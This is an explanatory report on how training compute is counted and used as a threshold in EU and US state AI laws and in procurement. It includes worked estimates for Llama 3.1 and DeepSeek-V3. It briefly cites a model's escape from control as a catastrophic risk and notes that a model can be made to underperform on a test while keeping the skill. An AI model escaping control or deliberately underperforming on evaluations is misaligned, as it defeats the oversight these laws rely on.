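# Measuring AI training compute and capability for regulation and public procurement

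## What is measured, and which decisions depend on it

Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate the largest artificial-intelligence models. They also restrict exports of the chips used to train those models, and they buy AI computers and services for public use. All of these activities require measurement. A law that covers only the most advanced models needs a rule for identifying them, and a contract for a computer must state how much computing the seller has to deliver. Lawmakers have mostly settled on identifying models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. The main alternatives are scores on tests of what a model can do and the revenue of the company that made it. Chips and computers are measured differently, using metrics based on speed.

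### Operations, and operations per second

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Computers store a floating-point number as a string of digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation, and one addition or multiplication of two such numbers is one FLOP. The AI Act, the European Union's general AI law of 2024, defines the term slightly more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

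FLOP measures the total number of operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures how many are performed per second. A cluster that sustains 10^20 FLOP/s performs 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A cluster half as fast takes 23 days to perform the same total. Chip makers advertise peak throughput, the highest speed the specification allows, but real work runs slower. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s that reached 40 percent of it would take 29 days.

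President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both units. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. People often confuse the two units, partly because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" look alike. The German magazine Digital Magazin finds this mistake surprisingly often, including in official documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the training thresholds in American bills as "floating-point operations per second". If that were the unit, 10^26 would describe a machine a million times faster than the clusters in the Biden order, and no such machine exists.

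### How developers build a model

A developer starts with one very large training run. The model reads text with the next word hidden and assigns a probability to each candidate, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) to make the correct word slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a model that is good at continuing text but not yet very useful as an assistant. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Running the finished model for users, called inference, requires further operations for every answer. The three American state laws described below count both the first run and post-training towards total training compute.

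Training compute became a stand-in for capability because a language model's prediction error falls predictably as compute grows. This error measures how little probability the model gave to the words that actually came next, and more compute reduces it by allowing more parameters and more training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, reported that the error falls along a smooth curve, roughly in proportion to C^-0.05, where C is the compute of a well-planned run. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11 percent, and the next 11 percent cut takes another factor of ten, which is why thresholds come in powers of ten. The curve describes prediction error under a given set of methods, and better methods shift it. It does not show which skills appear at which level of compute.

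### The decisions that need a number

The first decision is whom to regulate. The AI Act has two levels for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Every provider of such a model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also keep technical documentation, though free and open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the compute threshold for this upper level as a way to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies develop. The findings in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the official text of Senate Bill 53, set out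 a similar aim of tracking the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it.

A second decision is when a developer must report to regulators. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will reach it. This deadline is workable because large training runs take a lot of planning. Pinsent Masons notes that providers are expected to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, according to the Act's recitals. From January 2027, a large frontier developer (one that passes both the compute threshold and a revenue threshold) may not develop a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a disclosure statement on file, so it needs to know its status before training begins.

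Export control applies to hardware. An exporter needs to know whether a chip may be exported before it is shipped, when nobody can observe what the customer will compute with it, so the measure has to come from the chip's specification. US rules score a chip by its total processing performance, which is its peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

Public buyers face a different problem, because they need to judge what a supplier delivers. Senate Bill 53 provides for a state computing cluster called CalCompute, once the legislature funds it, and directs a consortium to work out its cost and who may use it. If a contract for such a cluster specified only peak speed, a supplier could meet its terms with a machine that researchers find slow. An agency that buys an AI service to process benefit claims, for instance, cares about how many claims the service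 processes correctly and has little reason to count computing operations.

### The compute thresholds in law

| Instrument | Line | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines on the AI Act | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose AI model | Published 18 July 2025; not legally binding |
| EU, AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
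| California, Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Frontier model | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act, first version | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute cost | Frontier model | Signed 19 December 2025; replaced before taking effect |
| New York, RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Frontier model | Amendment signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
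| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Frontier model | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| US, Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Reports to the federal government | Issued 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 |
| US, Executive Order 14110, biological models | 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological-sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Same dates |

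The American state definitions repeat the compute figure in the Biden order. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow California's wording on compute almost exactly. New York's first version also had a cost test, which the state dropped when it adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. There is no federal figure now; the June 2026 executive order on frontier models leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

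Compute thresholds serve three different legal purposes here. The 10^23 threshold is a rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it corresponds to the compute typical of a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset, but a model below it may be general-purpose and a model above it may not be. The figure was not very firm either. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the Commission's working paper, which suggested 10^22, with the final guidelines, which raised the figure tenfold.

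The 10^25 threshold is a presumption that a provider can contest by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, as of 27 July 2026, the Commission must amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect that day, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but left the threshold at 10^25.

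The three states define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that is broadly trained, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. A model below the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The statutes do not let developers seek an exemption for a model above the threshold or let regulators designate one below it.

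Llama 3 405B, which Meta released for anyone to download, falls between the two thresholds. Digital Magazin reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough to raise a presumption of systemic risk under EU law, but too little for the model to count as a frontier model under California law. Only a handful of models exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP today, according to an analysis of the Illinois law on the legal-news site Mondaq, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

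### Five tests for a measure

These laws are meant to address catastrophic risk, and they use the operation count as a proxy for it. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or a model's escape from control. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the New York and Illinois definitions are virtually identical. Five tests determine whether a proxy is robust enough to be the basis for a legal duty or a payment.

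1. The number tracks what matters. For a safety law that is the harm a model could cause or help someone cause, and for a buyer it is the work that gets done. An efficient model below a compute line can be more dangerous than a wasteful one just above it.
2. Two honest counters agree. Given the same records and the same rule, they should reach the same result, or at least land on the same side of the line. A disagreement by a factor of two is harmless for a model near 10^24 FLOP and decisive for one near 7 × 10^25.
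3. The number is available early enough. A duty to register before training needs a figure that exists before training. A test score cannot supply it, because there is nothing yet to test.
4. An outsider can check it. Otherwise the regulator is relying on the word of the company it regulates.
5. It stays informative once people are rewarded for moving it.

California's Senate Bill 53 includes something close to the middle three tests. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must favour definitions that let a developer know early whether it is covered, that are simple to apply, and that parties other than the developer can verify. It must also keep the definitions in line with technological developments, a requirement loosely related to the first test. The bill's list has no counterpart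 to the fifth test, which is a real omission because developers have a reason to stay under a threshold from the day it takes effect.

The fifth test is based on Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it as a means of control. The English window tax is an earlier example. Parliament began taxing houses by their windows in 1696, because richer people lived in houses with more of them and an assessor could count them from the street. Under the rates of 1747, a house with nine windows owed nothing on its windows, while a house with ten owed sixpence on every one, so the tenth window cost its owner five shillings a year. The rate rose again at fifteen windows and at twenty. *The Window Tax* (2015), a study of surviving tax records by the economists Wallace Oates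 and Robert Schwab, found that houses bunched at nine, fourteen and nineteen windows.

The window count was simple, available early and easy to check, but it became a worse measure of wealth because people could brick up windows without becoming poorer. Training compute is harder to reduce without a real loss. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations gives up some capability, unless it can recover that capability through better methods or by using more computation at inference, which the state definitions do not count. The easier it becomes to recover capability in these ways, the sooner a training compute threshold will become a worse measure of capability.

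## How the operations in a training run are counted

Developers usually calculate training compute instead of measuring it directly. They can count the operations that training requires, based on the model's design and the amount of text it processed, or use the hardware to estimate how many operations the chips performed while they ran. For a well-documented model, the two results can agree to within 20 percent. Both depend on which operations the developer counts as part of the training run, and that choice can change the total by far more than 20 percent.

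### Counting from the model's design

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Nearly all of the model's parameters are weights in large matrices. In the forward pass, which predicts the next token, the computer multiplies each weight by one number and adds the product to a running sum. This multiplication and addition count as 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

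Training also needs a backward pass, to work out how each weight contributed to the prediction error. Suppose a layer takes in a list of numbers x and produces y = Wx, where W is its matrix of weights. The layer above hands down a list g, which records how the error would change with each number in y. The computer then does two calculations:

- It multiplies g by the weights to find how the error depends on x. The layer below needs this result for its own backward pass.
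- It multiplies g by x to find how the error depends on each weight, and adds the answer to the totals from other tokens.

Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP per parameter per token. Adjusting the weights adds almost nothing, because it happens only once per batch of tokens and a batch can hold millions. For N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

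C ≈ 6 × N × D

D is the number of tokens processed, so text used twice in training counts twice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained on 164 passes through 61 billion tokens, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

The formula leaves out the operations that transformers, the standard design for language models, use to compare each token with earlier tokens in the context, since these comparisons involve no parameters. They increase the count by a fraction of roughly L / (12 × d), where L is the context length in tokens and d is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For a model with a width of 16,000, the increase is about 4 percent with a context of 8,000 tokens and about two-thirds with 128,000. Developers tend to do most of the first run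 on short contexts, so the omission usually matters little. The Commission sets a condition for using the formula but appears to have misstated it. Its footnote requires the number of parameters to be well above a twelfth of the context length, whereas Kaplan and colleagues, whose scaling paper it cites, compared the context length with the model's width. Any model with a billion parameters meets the Commission's condition even with a context of 128,000 tokens, since a twelfth of 128,000 is under 11,000.

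Llama 3.1 405B is a simple case because it is a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, it has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports the same total but may well have used the same formula, so the match is not an independent check.

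For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters, which are those used to process a given token. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. The others do no arithmetic for that token. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

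Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Someone following the Commission's guidelines could easily make this mistake, because they define N as the total number of parameters. That definition is correct for the dense models the Commission had in mind, but not for DeepSeek-V3. The Commission's more general formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, works for both designs.

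### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × seconds × peak throughput × utilisation

Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware estimate because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model's design requires by the number the chips could have performed at their peak. A hardware estimate that uses that figure simply reproduces the architecture count.

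Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are good examples because their parameter counts, token counts and chip-hours are all public, so anyone can try both methods on them. Both date from 2024 and are far behind current models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 for Llama. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800 hours for its first training run. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for 16-bit numbers. The Commission's annex puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second.

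| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Architecture count | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Operations possible at the 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Hardware estimate at 40 percent utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
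| Utilisation that would match the architecture count | 35 percent | 35 percent |

If utilisation is assumed to be 40 percent, both hardware estimates are about 16 percent higher than the architecture counts. Part of the gap for Llama could come from restarts or post-training, if the reported chip hours include them. The Commission assumed 50 percent utilisation in its two hardware examples. At that rate, the estimate for Llama would be 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 45 percent more than the architecture count.

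DeepSeek-V3's compute is harder to estimate from chip-hours because of its number format. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The implied utilisation is 35 percent against the 16-bit peak and 17 percent against the 8-bit peak, and neither peak is exactly right because the training mixed formats. An outsider who knew only the 2.788 million chip-hours for the whole project could reasonably take the 8-bit peak and assume 50 percent utilisation. The result would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the architecture count and only just below the EU threshold.

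DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. The company reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives the 2.664 million chip-hours in the table. That would take 54 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek says the first run took less than two months. An outsider can do this check quickly, but it would not catch a developer that left a whole training stage out of its figures.

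### Which operations belong in the total

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined both methods in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Their report, *Training Compute Thresholds*, notes that compute is difficult to estimate for complex architectures and that standard methods are needed. A standard has to specify both what to include in the count and how to calculate it.

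Under a recital of the AI Act, the total for the 10^25 threshold covers activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. The Commission concludes from this that providers should generally count all compute that contributed to those capabilities. For the general-purpose threshold of 10^23, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the count to include the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

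| Operations | European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | California |
|---|---|---|
| First run and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Attempts generated during reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule appears to cover them | Appear to count, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Count | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Need not count | Not mentioned |
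| Training models whose weights go into the final model | Count | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and discarded synthetic-data experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Need not count | Not mentioned |
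| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Neither regulator gives more weight to operations on numbers with more bits. The Commission explicitly states that precision does not affect the count, so DeepSeek-V3 has the same total as it would have had in 16-bit arithmetic, even though the 8-bit run needed less chip time. Only California explicitly includes integer operations, so a developer that trained partly in integers could argue that some of its operations don't count toward the EU total.

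Recomputation can add up to a third to the total. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them adds a full forward pass, which raises the count from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The architecture formula leaves out this extra work. A hardware estimate includes it if the utilisation figure covers all the work the chips did, but not if the figure covers only the work the model's design requires.

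Failed runs have a similar effect. Sometimes the prediction error jumps during training and does not recover, so engineers roll back to an earlier saved copy. Chip-hours include the abandoned operations, but a count based on the final sequence of tokens does not. The Commission does not address this case directly, though its general rule suggests that abandoned training need not count because it contributed nothing to the model's capabilities. A cautious provider might still include it. DeepSeek reports no rollbacks for DeepSeek-V3. Its chip-hours exclude earlier research and trial runs with different architectures and data. The Commission similarly excludes research that improves a model only through what people learn from it.

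Synthetic data can add much more to the count. Developers use existing models to write training examples and keep the best ones. The Commission gives the example of a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on 10, and requires it to count the generation of all 100. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, because it needs only a forward pass, while training on a token takes 6. If the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, and each sample is used once, the provider uses 20 FLOP per parameter on generation for every 6 on training, so generation accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute at this stage. California gives developers no guidance on whether any of the compute used for generation counts.

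In distillation, a model (the student) learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Under the EU rules, the compute used to produce private training data with the teacher counts towards the student's total, but the compute used to train the teacher does not. For example, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training. The smallest has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its first run took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the larger model took more than 50 times as much compute, which is not counted in the smaller model's total.

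The practical reason for this exclusion is that if every student's total included its teacher's operations, a small model trained on a few thousand examples could have the same total as the largest model in the world. But the exclusion also means that two models with equal totals can have had very different amounts of help. This affects DeepSeek-V3 as well, since DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to it from the R1 series of models.

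Reinforcement learning is the hardest part of training to count because it combines training with inference. The model generates attempts at a task (rollouts) using the same forward passes as when it answers a user, and a program or another model then scores them. If the developer trains once on every generated token, the rollouts take 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the updates take 6, so leaving out the rollouts misses a quarter of the total. If the developer discards nine attempts in ten, the calculation is the same as for synthetic data, and leaving out the rollouts misses most of the total for this stage.

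The Commission's annex does not mention rollouts, but a provider would have a hard time arguing that they fall outside the 10^25 count, because they contribute to the model's capabilities and are forward passes that generate private training data. The treatment of scoring is less clear. A provider need not count the compute used to train a reward model, but the annex has no explicit rule for the compute used to run it over millions of rollouts. California's wording is more direct because it names reinforcement learning, and generating rollouts is plainly part of that process.

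None of this made much difference for DeepSeek-V3, because post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2 percent. If a developer spends a third of a model's chip time on reinforcement learning, how rollouts are counted could decide whether the model crosses a threshold. The hardware method is also less reliable then, because chips typically have lower utilisation when generating text one token at a time than when processing long passages in parallel. Using a single utilisation figure for the whole project would therefore overstate the total.

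### The Commission's rules for estimating and reporting

Providers may use either method, or another of their choice, if in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers have to estimate compute before training is complete.

The 30 percent margin is unimportant for most models, but a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted error. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 is too imprecise to show which side of the threshold the model is on, so two people counting honestly could reach different legal results. The guidelines have no special procedure for this range. Notification depends on the estimate itself, which the provider must report to two significant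 figures, along with a description of how it arrived at the number.

A provider should estimate the total compute, including planned post-training, before it starts the first large run. If the estimate meets the threshold, the two-week notification period begins then. If it does not, the provider must keep monitoring its compute, even after release, because the Commission treats everything the provider later does to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP before release and another 2.5 × 10^24 in later updates would therefore cross the threshold while on the market.

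Developers sometimes merge several trained models by averaging their weights to get a better one, and the compute used to train all of them counts toward the merged model's total. If a provider averaged four models that it had trained separately with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

In its annex, the Commission also explains how it set the lower threshold. It estimated the compute for eight unnamed models with roughly one billion parameters, two from their hardware and six from their architecture. The results range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Model size accounts for little of this spread. A model with 600 million parameters took more compute than one with 3.8 billion because it trained on eleven times as many tokens. The consultation draft had included several research models below 10^23 FLOP. The Commission dropped them as unrepresentative of the commercial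 models the law is meant to cover, which is why the threshold rose tenfold. The highest estimate is one of the two based on hardware, and it assumes 50 percent utilisation. At the 35 percent implied for Llama and DeepSeek-V3, it would fall to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would not have changed the conclusion.

### When someone else modifies the model

The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

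The Commission chose a relative test because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed limit would have caught modest changes to large models while missing extensive changes to small ones. To reach the threshold, a company modifying Llama 3.1 405B would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to about 10 million H100-hours. Even the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is about as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

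The duties of a modifier that passes the test depend on the original model. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the documentation, copyright policy and data summary only have to cover the modification. If the original had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new model has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks itself. Compute is a crude test for this purpose because, for example, fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the compute used to train the original.

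California has no equivalent fraction. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use" to train a frontier model. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to modify an open model that took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, it becomes a provider under the Commission's rule of thumb, because it has used 40 percent as much compute as the original run. In California, the modified model is a frontier model because the original run counts towards its total, but it is less certain that the company is a frontier developer. Read literally, the definition covers only the computing power that the company used itself, which is below 10^26 FLOP. However, a regulator could argue that the company also used the original run by building on it.

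The reference to intention means that a developer that has started a run and plans to exceed 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, even if it has completed only a small part of the run. Like the EU's advance notification, this requires a forecast, but California prescribes neither a method nor a permitted error.

### Estimating models that developers do not disclose

Developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours, so outsiders have to use the same formulas with inferred inputs. The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Estimators may learn the size of a cluster from company announcements and the length of a run from staff remarks. They can roughly estimate the number of active parameters from the finished model's price and speed. Without such evidence,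 they can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known, although this assumes that the developers used similarly efficient methods.

These uncertainties compound. Suppose an outsider believes that a developer used between 40,000 and 80,000 H100s for between 60 and 100 days, at a utilisation between 30 and 50 percent. Each range seems fairly narrow, but multiplied together they give a total anywhere from 6 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The three true values are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, so a total near the middle is more probable than one near either extreme. Still, the outsider cannot tell from this estimate whether the model exceeds California's threshold of 10^26.

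Epoch had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP when the Commission's guidelines came out, and another 126 that were possibly above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. More than a third of the candidates were therefore uncertain. Such estimates are good enough to follow a trend over several powers of ten and to help a regulator decide which companies to ask. They are much weaker as evidence that a particular developer has crossed a threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that compute regulation in the EU and the United States has relied on figures that developers report themselves.

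## The case for training compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept that training compute is a rough measure. They argue that regulators can use it to decide which models to examine, then use better evidence to decide what the developers of those models must do. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out this view in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

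They argue that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and easier to reverse its consequences should be. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, can begin at the threshold, but the developer should be free to drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Regulators already use similar filters in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

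The AI Act mostly follows this design, because providers can contest its presumption of systemic risk. The three state laws don't allow such a challenge, so the filter also determines which models they cover. Heim and Koessler would not use compute in most AI law. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, and small models can infringe copyright just as large ones can.

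### What a filter needs

Heim and Koessler look for a metric that correlates with risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent, is available early, can be verified externally and is linked to the developer's costs.

Correlation with risk is the most important criterion for a filter, and the one compute meets least well. The argument for a correlation is that more compute lowers prediction error, lower error usually brings more capability, and more capability brings more risk. A capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. People also rely on it more, so its failures do more harm. But each step in this argument holds only imperfectly. On some tasks larger models did worse, at least until developers scaled them further, and some skills seem to appear suddenly. More accurate models also fail less often, which reduces risk. If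 each step had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. The computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that compute is a good enough proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler also call compute a very crude proxy, but reply that she overlooks the limited function they intend for it.

Compute is easier to measure than capability. It is a single number that stays comparable from year to year, while tests go out of date. Heim and Koessler argue for counting only the first large training run, because scaling laws describe that run and recounting for every fine-tuned version would be burdensome. They also found that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the compute total, and at most 14 percent apart from one small robotics model. Counting post-training, as the EU and state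 rules do, now looks safer, because a developer could otherwise stay under a threshold by doing much of its training through reinforcement learning.

Heim and Koessler do not consider the exact counting rules critical, because training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30 percent disagreement between two counts equals just over two months of growth. For a provider close to the threshold, however, that disagreement could still determine whether its model falls above or below it.

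Compute is also hard to reduce without losing capability. A test score is easier to hold down, because a developer can make the model do badly on one test while keeping the underlying skill. Better methods do let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion, but a regulator misses an equally capable model either way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could evade a threshold more deliberately, by training several models that each stay below it and combining their outputs, or by moving its training to a country with looser rules.

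Because developers can estimate compute before training, a regulator can require strong security from the first day of a run. Cloud companies could use the chip-hours they bill to help verify the total, without seeing the model's design or data.

### How compute compares with other metrics

Heim and Koessler used their own judgement to rate eleven metrics in what they call a first-pass ranking. The table gives seven of the metrics.

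| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before development | External verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Prediction error | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No | Medium |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
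| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Training compute gets only a medium rating for tracking risk, lower than several alternatives, but it scores well on every other criterion. Direct estimates of risk would be the ideal basis for a decision, but general-purpose AI has little historical data and can go wrong in a vast number of ways, so the estimates depend on expert judgement. User numbers are easy to count, but only after release, and they do not reflect the danger that someone steals a model before it has any users.

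Effective compute tries to correct for better methods by estimating how much compute developers would have needed to reach the same performance without them. If a model took 10^25 FLOP to train with methods four times as efficient as those of a reference year, its effective compute would be 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Some proposals would state a threshold in the compute of a particular year, much as economists state prices in constant dollars. But the size of the correction depends on the performance measure used to compare methods, and researchers have not agreed on which measure to use. Heim and Koessler call the metric promising but advise regulators not to use it yet.

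### Why a compute threshold spares small developers

Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups without the law having to define a small company. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10^26 about $70 million. They assume $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they admit is optimistic, and their totals imply that the chips run at about 72 percent of their 16-bit peak. The figures for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 imply 35 percent, which would raise the cost of the 10^26 run to about $145 million. These cost estimates exclude staff and earlier experiments.

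A lower threshold would exempt far fewer developers. Pistillo and colleagues note that only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 did when they wrote. The protection also weakens over time because the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that costs $145 million today would cost under $40 million in four years, within reach of a well-funded start-up.

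The three current state definitions of a frontier model have no cost test, so they will cover smaller developers as compute prices fall. One solution is to add such a test. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered a model above 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Compute in court, and how to update a threshold

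Pistillo, Heim and colleagues argue that compute could matter even where no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, a court has to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. It might find harm from a very large run more foreseeable, because scaling laws predict that such runs produce more capable models. If a company had promised safeguards that grow with capability, its training compute could help a court decide whether it had kept the promise. The Food and Drug Administration could treat a large change in training compute as one sign that the software in a medical device needs a new review. Pistillo and colleagues present these ideas as possibilities and acknowledge that American courts have rarely imposed liability for defective software.

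Its advice on updating is more immediately useful. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect, but Congress could let an agency put a new threshold into force first and take comments afterwards. Congress would have to grant such powers clearly, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A survey of American agencies also found that they were more likely to review their rules when they had a fixed review interval. California's annual deadline fits that finding, although the department's task is only to recommend changes.

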